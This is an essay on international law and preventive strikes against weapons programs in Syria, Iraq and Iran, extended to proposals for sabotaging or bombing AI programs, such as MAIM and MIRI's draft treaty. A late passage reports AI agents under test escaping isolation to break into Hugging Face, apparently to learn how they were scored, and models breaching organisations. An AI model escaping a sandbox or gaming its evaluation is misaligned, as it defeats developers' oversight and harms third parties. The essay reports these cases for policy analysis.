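Britain's justification comes closer to a purely protective claim than any other that governments have given for destroying a weapons capability, since Britain did not say that Syria threatened it. The strikes came after the killings in Douma, so they could relieve suffering only by preventing later attacks, and the justification therefore depended on Britain's forecast that such attacks were "highly likely". Conventional weapons also killed far more Syrians than chemical ones did, and the strikes did nothing to stop their use, so it is difficult to say that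 the strikes relieved distress on the scale that the first condition describes.

Few international lawyers accept that the British test is law. Dapo Akande, then a professor at Oxford, wrote an opinion on it for the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. Akande (2018), in *UK Government's Legal Position on Syria Strike*, contrasted the test with Britain's grounds for its other recent wars: collective self-defence, the Iraqi government's consent and, in Libya, the Council's authority. He concluded that the government's position "quite clear[ly]" did not accurately reflect international law (Akande, *Opinion of Professor Dapo Akande*, a reprint of the text).

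Russia called the UN Security Council's *8233rd meeting* (2018) on the day of the strikes. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, read out a statement by Putin condemning an act of aggression committed "without permission from the Security Council". Putin said that Russian experts had visited Douma and found no trace of chlorine or any other toxic agent. He also complained that the West had attacked without waiting for OPCW inspectors, who had just arrived in Syria. Nebenzia accused the three governments of wanting to dismember the country.

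China's ambassador, Ma Zhaoxu, was more restrained and did not claim that anyone had staged the attack. According to the United Nations' *Following Air Strikes against Suspected Chemical Weapons Sites in Syria*, he said that any action bypassing the Council violated the Charter, and that nobody should prejudge the result of an impartial investigation.

Russia's draft resolution would have condemned the strikes and demanded that the three states stop. Only Bolivia, China and Russia voted for it, while eight members voted against and four abstained. The result was humiliating for Russia, but it did not amount to approval of the British test. Sweden voted against because it found the text unbalanced. Côte d'Ivoire also voted against, although its ambassador said force needed the Council's authorisation. Kazakhstan abstained after saying the strikes were unjustified. Ethiopia's ambassador explained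 that the draft would have failed anyway, because the states it condemned could veto it. Poland and the Netherlands sympathised with the strikes, but Britain seems to have been alone in defending humanitarian intervention as a legal right.

Russia had a fair point about the inspectors, since the states that attacked Syria could have waited a few weeks and nothing suggests that another chemical attack was imminent. But the OPCW team could then establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who, and Russia had ended the inquiry that could have identified the culprit. Nebenzia replied that this inquiry had existed in April 2017 and had not stopped the United States from bombing the airbase. That is true, but it does not explain why Russia later abolished the inquiry. In January 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped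 chlorine cylinders on Douma, killing 43 people.

### Sanctions without permission to attack

The most drastic disarmament that China and Moscow ever supported was imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait and a coalition drove it out. In April 1991, both voted for Resolution 687, which obliged Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in nuclear weapons. In November 2002, they voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to comply and sent inspectors back. China, France and Russia declared jointly that the resolution did not make the use of force automatic. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and claimed that the Council's older resolutions on Iraq allowed the invasion. The inspectors had asked for more time and had found no stockpiles, and the occupying armies found none either.

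After that, China and Russia took more care over the wording of Council resolutions on weapons programs. A resolution that invokes Chapter VII without limiting itself to Article 41 may leave room to argue that it allows force. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the United States wanted a resolution under Chapter VII. China and Russia agreed once the text said that the Council was taking measures under Article 41, and Resolution 1718 passed unanimously. Over the next eleven years the Council repeatedly tightened the sanctions, and both states voted in favour each time. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and limited its imports of fuel.

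China and Russia did the same over Iran. In February 2006 both voted at the IAEA to report Iran to the Security Council. Between December 2006 and June 2010 they supported four rounds of sanctions, all under Article 41. In the last round, Resolution 1929, the Council stressed that nothing in the text compelled states to use or threaten force. Russia later demanded a similar statement in the first draft resolution on Syria but did not get it.

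These votes show that China and Russia accept danger to others as a reason to apply pressure. They agreed that North Korea and Iran had to stop, even though those two countries objected, and they supported measures that hurt both despite having good relations with them. But they refused to accept that the danger justified bombing.

China and Russia have become less willing even to apply pressure through sanctions. In May 2022 both vetoed new sanctions on North Korea after it tested more missiles, although the other thirteen Security Council members supported them. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions, while China abstained.

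### Israel and the United States attack Iran, June 2025

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later went well beyond the limits. By the summer of 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duty to cooperate with inspectors, with China and Russia voting against.

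Israel attacked the next day. It said it had to strike pre-emptively because this was the last chance to stop Iran from building a bomb. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. The United States then wrote to the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop the threat that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. Neither state argued that Iran was about to attack with one. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, though the size of the stockpile worried him.

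At the Council's meeting on the day of the American strikes, Nebenzia compared Washington's case with the false claims it had made about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said that diplomacy over Iran's nuclear program had not been exhausted. China, Russia and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution that called for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire and condemned attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. It did not name Israel or the United States, perhaps to attract more votes. The United States could have vetoed it in any case. A ceasefire began two days later, and the sponsors do not appear to have put the draft to a vote.

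### The return of UN sanctions

Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the 2015 agreement, included an unusual procedure later known as snapback. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote. China and Russia had therefore agreed in advance that they could not use their vetoes to protect Iran from the return of those sanctions.

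Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to delay the decision by six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

China and Russia said the procedure was invalid and that they would not recognise the sanctions. They argued that the Europeans had broken their promises under the agreement and skipped its steps for settling disputes. They also had some reason to blame the United States, which had left the agreement while Iran was still keeping it. But the text of Resolution 2231 did not clearly make snapback depend on the good behaviour of the state that triggered it, and most Council members evidently thought the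 procedure valid.

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which would end the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear program. If snapback was invalid, as China and Russia claimed, the program was no longer on the Council's agenda after that date.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian diplomats were still negotiating. At the UN Security Council that day, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the world had long agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon. He called this "a matter of global security" and said the United States was acting lawfully to prevent it (Free Malaysia Today, *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges ‘war crime’*, 2026). Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said his country had acted to stop "an existential threat before it became irreversible" (The Whistler,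 *UN Security Council Divided Over US-Israeli Strikes On Iran*).

Waltz came close to making a claim on behalf of everyone, citing UN resolutions that Iran had ignored. China and Russia had voted for those resolutions, so they could hardly deny that the Council did not want Iran to have a bomb. But the Council had never authorised anyone to enforce this by war.

Nebenzia called the attack "unprovoked" and a "betrayal of diplomacy". Mondo's *Prijeti nam katastrofa*, citing the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that he rejected the American claim that the attack was meant to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and said Iran had consistently denied any plan to make one. In Mail.ru's *Постпред Иравани*, he says the attackers' real aim was to destroy a state they found inconvenient. He also warned that the fighting endangered nuclear safety. Russia was badly placed to give that warning,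 since its troops had shelled and seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022.

Fu called the strikes "brazen". He found it shocking that they came during negotiations and asked for an immediate end to military action, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *Rusya ile Çin'den BM'de ABD ve İsrail'in İran'a yönelik saldırılarına tepki*. Other members were divided. Several mainly criticised Iran, which had responded by firing at neighbouring states, and France's ambassador said Iran had reduced its cooperation with the IAEA and had not taken the chance to make a deal.

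*Iran urges UN Security Council to condemn US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that in July Iran asked the Council to condemn another attack on a nuclear facility, an American missile strike on the Darkhovin power plant. Darkhovin was under construction in south-west Iran and was not an enrichment plant, so the strike would be harder to defend as a way to stop Iran from building a bomb. The Council is not known to have condemned the strike, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution that did.

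China and Russia were by then trying to keep Iran's nuclear program off the Council's agenda. In June the Council discussed it over their objections, after a procedural vote, which no member can veto. China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, said certain countries had insisted on discussing an issue the Council had already closed, according to the Global Times' *Threats of force or imposition of war* (2026). In July Russia objected to using the Council for "political score-settling" with Iran, in the words of Press TV's *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026).

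In September, China and Russia joined Iran in calling a draft resolution before the IAEA's board illegal, as Press TV's *Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution* (2026) reports. The board still voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, as it had in 2006, when China and Russia supported the referral. When the Council met on the new referral in late October, Russia said the meeting was unlawful and China criticised American policy, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

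### The objections, and how good they are

China and Russia have objected to each of these attacks on the ground that the Security Council had not authorized it. They are usually right about the law, because a claim of self-defence against a weapon that does not yet exist is very weak. But over Iran, it has become less convincing that they want the Council to decide. They say a state worried about Iran's nuclear program should go to the Council, and since October 2025 they have also said that the Council should not discuss the program. They could still argue that someone should propose a new resolution, though they would presumably veto it.

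China and Russia's objection that no attack was imminent applies to Osirak and to both attacks on Iran. It has little bearing on Britain's case for using force in Syria, because Britain did not claim self-defence. Russia instead denied that the chemical attack in Syria had happened. This was riskier, because inspectors could later check whether it had.

The argument that inspectors or diplomats should have more time has a mixed record. It was right about Iraq in 2003, when the weapons did not exist, and reasonable in February 2026, when talks were under way. In Syria, inspectors removed most of the declared stockpile, which bombing could not have done safely. But Syria kept some of its weapons, and Russia later shut down the investigation it said the West should have waited for. The argument is also weaker when the target obstructs inspectors, as Iran did after June 2025, although Iran was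 reacting to the bombing.

Russia often adds that the attacker really wants to overthrow the government. China seldom speculates about motives, at least in the Council. The accusation fitted the 2018 strikes on Syria badly, since they lasted one night and hit three sites, and Assad stayed in power for more than six years afterwards. It fits the 2026 war with Iran much better. Trump announced the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, moments before the Council met, and Waltz's list of aims covered Iran's missiles, navy and allied militias as well as its nuclear program. As in Libya, governments that feared what a regime might do ended up attacking the regime itself, though the 2018 strikes show that this does not always happen.

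### Has either ever accepted such a strike?

Neither China nor Russia is known to have accepted another state's claim that a weapons program was dangerous enough to justify bombing it. Several times they have agreed that a program was dangerous, but they responded with sanctions, inspections or an agreement to remove the weapons. In 1991 they let the Security Council compel Iraq to disarm, but Iraq had just invaded a neighbour and lost a war.

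Russia has used the argument itself. In his speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Putin said that Ukraine's leaders wanted to acquire nuclear weapons and that Russia would not let this happen. Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and there was no evidence that it was building any. Putin made the point in passing, and he was talking about a danger to Russia. Still, Troyanovsky had condemned the same doctrine in 1981.

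Russia also alleged that Ukraine and the United States were running a military biological program in Ukrainian laboratories. In November 2022 it asked the Council to set up an investigation, and China was the only other member to vote in favour. China's vote gave some support to Russia's accusation, but the proposal did not ask the Council to approve the invasion.

China has a particular reason to distrust preventive strikes, since other states considered them against its own nuclear program. Ireland's ambassador told the Council in 1981 that at least three times since 1945 a state must have been tempted to attack a rival that was about to get nuclear weapons. He named no states, but China is an obvious candidate for one of those rivals. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev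 showed no interest. China tested its first device the next year. In August 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on the border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it opposed the idea, and the Soviet Union did not attack the sites.

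## What would a humanity-protective case for striking an AI program claim?

The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites because it feared for its own security. A state that wanted to attack a rival's AI program could give the same reason, or it could claim to be protecting everyone, including the rival's own people. No government is known to have publicly used the second claim to justify force. The arguments so far come from researchers and technology executives and mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

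### Sabotage to stop a monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is loosely modelled on nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they think the fear of sabotage will discourage such bids.

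Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on state survival and do not present it as a case for rescuing anybody else. A state with sole control of superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that its rivals could not counter, such as a way to find hidden nuclear submarines or a reliable missile defence. Or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would feel threatened either way and would act before they knew which danger they faced.

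Sabotage would begin with espionage. Next, agents or hackers would covertly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. They want states to build data centres far from cities, agree on the order of these steps and let rivals inspect their facilities.

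They also write that a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This leaves the judgment entirely to the attacker, which is what Ireland's ambassador objected to after Israel bombed Osirak.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, tried to answer other problems that critics soon raised. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state which fully automated its AI research could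 turn a small lead into a huge one.

Wildeford and Delaney also thought that MAIM lacked the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project before it could hurt them. They compared this with American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. That comparison weakens their claim of self-defence, because neither the United States nor Israel argued in June 2025 that Iran was about to attack with a nuclear weapon. Lawyers would call most of the action MAIM involves preventive, since the danger is not yet imminent.

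In a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney put the chance that MAIM would delay AI development by six months or more at about 25 per cent. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States was ahead. He thought it 70 per cent likely that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60 per cent likely that China would then attack, and 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. These figures are one researcher's guesses. He also noted that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, whereas missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

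### Airstrikes to enforce a ban

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for using force on behalf of everyone. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted states to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He believed the danger did not depend on who built the system, since "we all live or die as one".

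Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people share his worries, argued about bombing countries that had never signed the AI ban. One said this could not count as enforcing a treaty. Another replied that a country that flagrantly made biological weapons could expect much the same treatment, even if it had never signed the ban on them.

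MIRI's researchers later turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would monitor large groups of AI chips and ban training runs above a trillion trillion calculations, a limit some leading models of 2025 exceeded.

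Article XII of the draft, "Protective Actions", allows a member state to sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. This applies to states that never joined or have left. Force is a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". States that fear a sudden leap in AI might well think every case is time-sensitive.

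Article XII contains some of the limits that Resolution 1973 lacked. It forbids states to use protective action as a pretext for regime change, and it requires the attacker to publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping. The attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended. But any single member can decide to attack, and an Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. That council would start with two members, the United States and China, the states best able to carry out such an attack. In a companion version, *Article XII*, the council must also report its review to a conference of all the parties.

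### "It threatens us" and "it threatens everyone"

A state that fears a rival will use AI to dominate the world can attack the rival's program and keep its own, but it is then protecting its own position, even if other countries also benefit. If the danger is instead that nobody will be able to control the system, it matters much less who builds it. A state that bombed a rival's data centre for this reason while continuing similar work would be creating the danger it claimed to prevent. It would have to show that its own program was much safer, and few outsiders would take its word for that.

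Hendrycks and colleagues use both claims but rely mostly on the first. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to the second when they write that even allies would have reason to fear a state that let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. MIRI's draft relies mainly on the second claim. It would require its members to restrict their own programs before attacking anyone else's.

Even so, the draft's legal basis for force is self-defence. Article XII states that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member, and invokes Article 51 of the Charter. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the members as a "defensive military coalition". This is convenient because the Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself but not a right to defend humanity. It also means states that disagree about the danger could be attacked by states that claim to be saving them.

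### Humanitarian intervention and R2P

Humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's authority has little support in law, and an AI program would be a weak case for it. Britain's test for the 2018 strikes on Syria first requires extreme distress that needs urgent relief, but nobody is suffering yet from a model that is still in training. A government could argue that distress was about to begin, but it would have to persuade the international community as a whole, and even AI specialists disagree. The doctrine is also meant to protect people inside the target state, who would be only a small share of those at risk.

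R2P fits no better, because technological catastrophe is not one of its four crimes. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states might extend one of the four, crimes against humanity, to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". For that crime, the International Criminal Court's treaty currently requires a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. A company that trains a dangerous model because it underestimates the risk isn't directing an attack at anyone.

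*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, by the American law professor Lubin, similarly argues that preparations for war usually lack the intent or direct link to harm that the gravest crimes require. If states did adopt the wider definition, a court could prosecute the researcher, but R2P would still leave the use of force to the Security Council. By contrast, a government that used AI to massacre its population would be committing one of the four crimes.

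### Self-defence

Building a powerful AI system is not an armed attack, and no general rule forbids it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit. Lubin finds that the UN Charter's rules do little to restrain the peacetime development of new military technology. A bid for superintelligence could leave other states much weaker, but losing a lead does not give them the right to use force.

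The next question is whether an attack is imminent. Webster's strict test from the Caroline case would rule out nearly every strike on an unfinished program. Some governments, including Britain's, read imminence more loosely, also considering how likely and how grave the attack is and whether there will be a later chance to stop it. This looser reading helps the case for a strike, because its supporters fear that a state which waits will be too late.

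The strength of the case depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do its own research. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put the step from there to superintelligence at months or years. Other states would then have time to try diplomacy first. They report that Abecassis thinks the step could take only days or weeks. In that case, a state would have to strike before the process began, on much weaker evidence that it would happen.

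Even on the loose reading, somebody has to be about to attack. If a state claims that an AI program threatens it, it needs evidence that its rival would use superintelligence to attack and not just to gain influence. If it claims that the program threatens everyone, there may be no state that intends any attack. Some lawyers think intention does not matter, and that violence started by mistake or by a machine can still be an armed attack if it is serious enough. On that view, a state could perhaps defend itself against an AI system that was already attacking it, but the view does not cover the possibility that a model in training will one day turn out to be uncontrollable.

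AI agents have already broken into computers without authorisation, but the effects have been far smaller than those of an armed attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the case in August. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

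Nobody is known to have died in these intrusions, and no state is known to have called them a use of force. In the Nicaragua case the Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest forms of force, judged by their scale and effects. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the best-documented case is not clearly international. A company's act would normally count as a state's own only if the state had directed or controlled the company, though a government also has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other countries.

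The intrusions make the worry about control more credible, since developers failed to keep their own agents inside a test. They are a good reason for inspections, compensation or criminal investigations. They are very weak evidence about the probability of extinction, and they would not justify bombing OpenAI's data centres.

### Necessity

The plea of necessity can apply to dangers that no state intends. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. A state can excuse a breach of its obligations if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. A state also cannot rely on necessity if it helped to cause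 the situation, which is a problem for a state that has been racing to build the same technology.

In 1967 Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil leaking from it. No state protested, and the Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity. Striking a data centre on another state's territory would be much harder to justify as necessity than bombing a wreck at sea that its owners had abandoned.

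In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a peril far in the future could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. But Hungary, which had abandoned its part of the project for fear of environmental damage, lost on this point because the danger was too uncertain. Someone who was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone could try to use the Court's wording, but a government that thought the risk was 10 per cent could not.

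Article 26 rules out a plea of necessity for any breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside even by agreement. The Commission's examples include the ban on aggression. The Commission also did not intend necessity to create a new exception to the rules on force. A state that bombed a data centre would therefore have little chance of excusing it as necessity, even though some lawyers argue that a small use of force falls short of aggression and so might escape Article 26.

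Necessity might be a stronger defence for a state that quietly corrupted a training run. States disagree about whether hacking into computers abroad always violates sovereignty. Lubin cites an American defence department lawyer who said in 2020 that there did not appear to be a rule against every such intrusion. Causing physical damage is legally riskier. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force. The early steps of MAIM are therefore easier to defend in law than the later ones.

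### A Council decision or consent by treaty

The Security Council could avoid most of these problems. It has read "threat to the peace" in Article 39 broadly. In 2004 it applied the term to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general, and in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could find that an AI program was such a threat, cut off the state's supply of chips or order it to accept inspections, and authorise force if those measures would not be enough.

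The United States and China have the leading AI programs, and each can veto any Security Council decision to authorize force. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, which allows it to authorize force. In practice, the Council could act only against a program in another country, and only if no permanent member wanted to protect it.

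MIRI's draft relies on consent instead. States can agree in advance to let others use force on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives it the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, though it has never used this right. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty that allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to take action to restore the country's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and governments and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force.

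Consent of this kind works best between members that still accept the treaty when the strike takes place. If a government objects then, lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent is enough. A treaty clearly cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The draft treats a state that has left the agreement as a legitimate target, but that state would no longer be bound by it either. If powerful states got others to sign by threatening to bomb them, the law of treaties would make that consent void.

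Scher and colleagues partly recognise this, which may be why they also invoke self-defence. They cite precedents, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. The Security Council had not clearly authorised either, so these attacks show that states use force in this way but not that it is lawful.

### How the case differs from Libya

When the Security Council voted on Libya, people had already died and every government could see the army moving towards Benghazi. An AI program that was going to kill everyone might look the same from outside as one that was going to produce useful software. Those who fear AI most also warn that there may be no smaller disaster first to show whether they are right, because the first loss of control could be final.

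Experts disagree about how likely such a disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI that outperforms humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, while most gave a lower figure. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, said 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 per cent for a civilisation-scale disaster. These figures are about AI as a whole, but a government planning an airstrike would need to know how dangerous one particular program was, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

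The argument is not absurd even if the probability is low. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone feared in Benghazi. But the same arithmetic can justify nearly any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. With today's population, even that risk means 24,000 expected deaths, more than most estimates of the toll of the 2011 war in Libya. Any such calculation must also account for how much of the danger the strike would remove and the chance that it would start a nuclear war.

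One strike might remove little of the danger. Coalition aircraft could stop the column outside Benghazi, and no other army was waiting to replace it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped its AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, the delay would probably be a couple of years. Destroying the leading program might gain a similar amount of time. They also say that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so the number of potentially dangerous sites would keep growing.

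The attackers would then face NATO's problem in Libya. They could destroy the chips, but the researchers, the factories and a government that wanted to rebuild would remain. Article XII of the draft forbids regime change, but Western leaders also said in 2011 that removing Gaddafi by force was not their mandate.

The people at risk from superintelligence would include the attacker's own citizens, whereas Gaddafi's tanks did not threaten any British or American city. This would give the attacker a stronger motive to act, but would also make it a less impartial judge of the evidence. Libya's rebels and the Arab League had asked for help. Nobody can make such a request on behalf of all humanity, and the people living near the data centre might prefer the risk from AI to the risk from missiles.

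The targets would be different too. NATO's clearest targets were tanks and artillery, while a company's data centre is normally a civilian object. Under the laws of war, it becomes a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A military AI project might qualify, but preventing a future accident is not obviously a military advantage. Power plants that serve data centres can also supply homes and hospitals. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes killing leading AI researchers, most of whom are civilians.

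MIRI's draft tells states to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, since an attacker must take all feasible precautions and call off a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. But a government that counts the survival of humanity as the military advantage will consider almost no number of civilian deaths excessive.

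## Would China or Russia accept that case?

Chinese and Russian diplomats have told the Security Council that AI might escape human control, which is also the fear behind proposals to strike AI programs. But in the same speeches they defended each state's right to develop and regulate the technology at home, and Russia has questioned whether the Council should discuss AI.

### China: human control and national sovereignty

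The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, said that states had to keep the technology from running away "like a wild horse". According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he also wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He did not say who would decide to pause AI, but he probably meant each government within its own borders, since he also wanted countries to set rules that suited their national conditions. He accused certain developed countries of "maliciously" obstructing other countries' technological development, and he opposed using AI to undermine another country's sovereignty.

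Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, briefed the same meeting as an outside expert. He went much further than Zhang, saying that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In response, he proposed that the Council consider setting up a working group.

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Both call for safe, controllable AI and respect for national sovereignty. They set out principles and plans for cooperation but give no state the power to enforce them on another. Ma Zhaoxu, by then a vice foreign minister, cited the Initiative at the Council in September 2025 and said countries urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level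 Meeting* (2025).

Fu Cong, who succeeded Zhang as ambassador, has maintained this position. China Daily (2024) reports him telling the Council that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI. In September 2026, according to Xinhua, he called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks but defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology. He also opposed deliberate attacks on civilian facilities, though he was talking about attacks with AI weapons, not attacks on data centres.

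Fu's speech to the Council on 24 November 2026 is more relevant to a preventive strike. Xinhua reports that he opposed using a technological lead to violate other countries' sovereignty and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. He said new technology had greatly shortened the time for making decisions. In his view, the more urgent a situation is, the more restraint governments should show and the more room they should leave for diplomacy. MIRI's draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach, since it lets a state use force without first going to the Council when time is short.

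### Russia: the wrong forum

In July 2023 Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council that attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace were "somewhat far-fetched". In the *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy*, which Russia's mission to the UN published, he also opposed "supra-national oversight bodies" for AI and any rules that reach across borders. He thought the main danger came from the technology's Western pioneers, not from AI itself.

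If this objection holds and AI cannot be a threat to the peace, the Council cannot act against it under Chapter VII, and Russia need not discuss whether a particular strike would be proportionate. Russia's doubts about the forum are not just an excuse, though. Brazil, which has no leading AI program to protect, also warned at the 2023 meeting against treating AI mainly as a security matter, and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly.

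Russia has since become more worried about AI, but it still opposes raising the issue at the Security Council. Its delegate said in December 2024 that the Council was not an appropriate place to consider AI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In September 2025 Polyanskiy warned that a race to outpace geopolitical rivals, with a technology "not yet fully known or controllable", might create existential risks for humanity. TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reports that he still thought it too early to raise the issue at the Council. A threat to humanity's existence would seem reason enough to raise it. But Polyanskiy blamed the race for that threat, so his warning gives little support to a state that bombs its rival's data centre while continuing to race with its own.

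Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, gave a more political reason in September 2026. He said that Western members dominated the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach to AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). He preferred specialised forums, and pointed out that an expert group in Geneva had just agreed by consensus on a report about autonomous weapons. He accepted that people must control AI, and that this could include shutting systems down, but said that each state decides the exact forms of control for itself. TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes* reports that the ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council in November that the UN Charter and international law remained as relevant as ever despite technological change. So he is unlikely to welcome a new exception to the rules on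 force.

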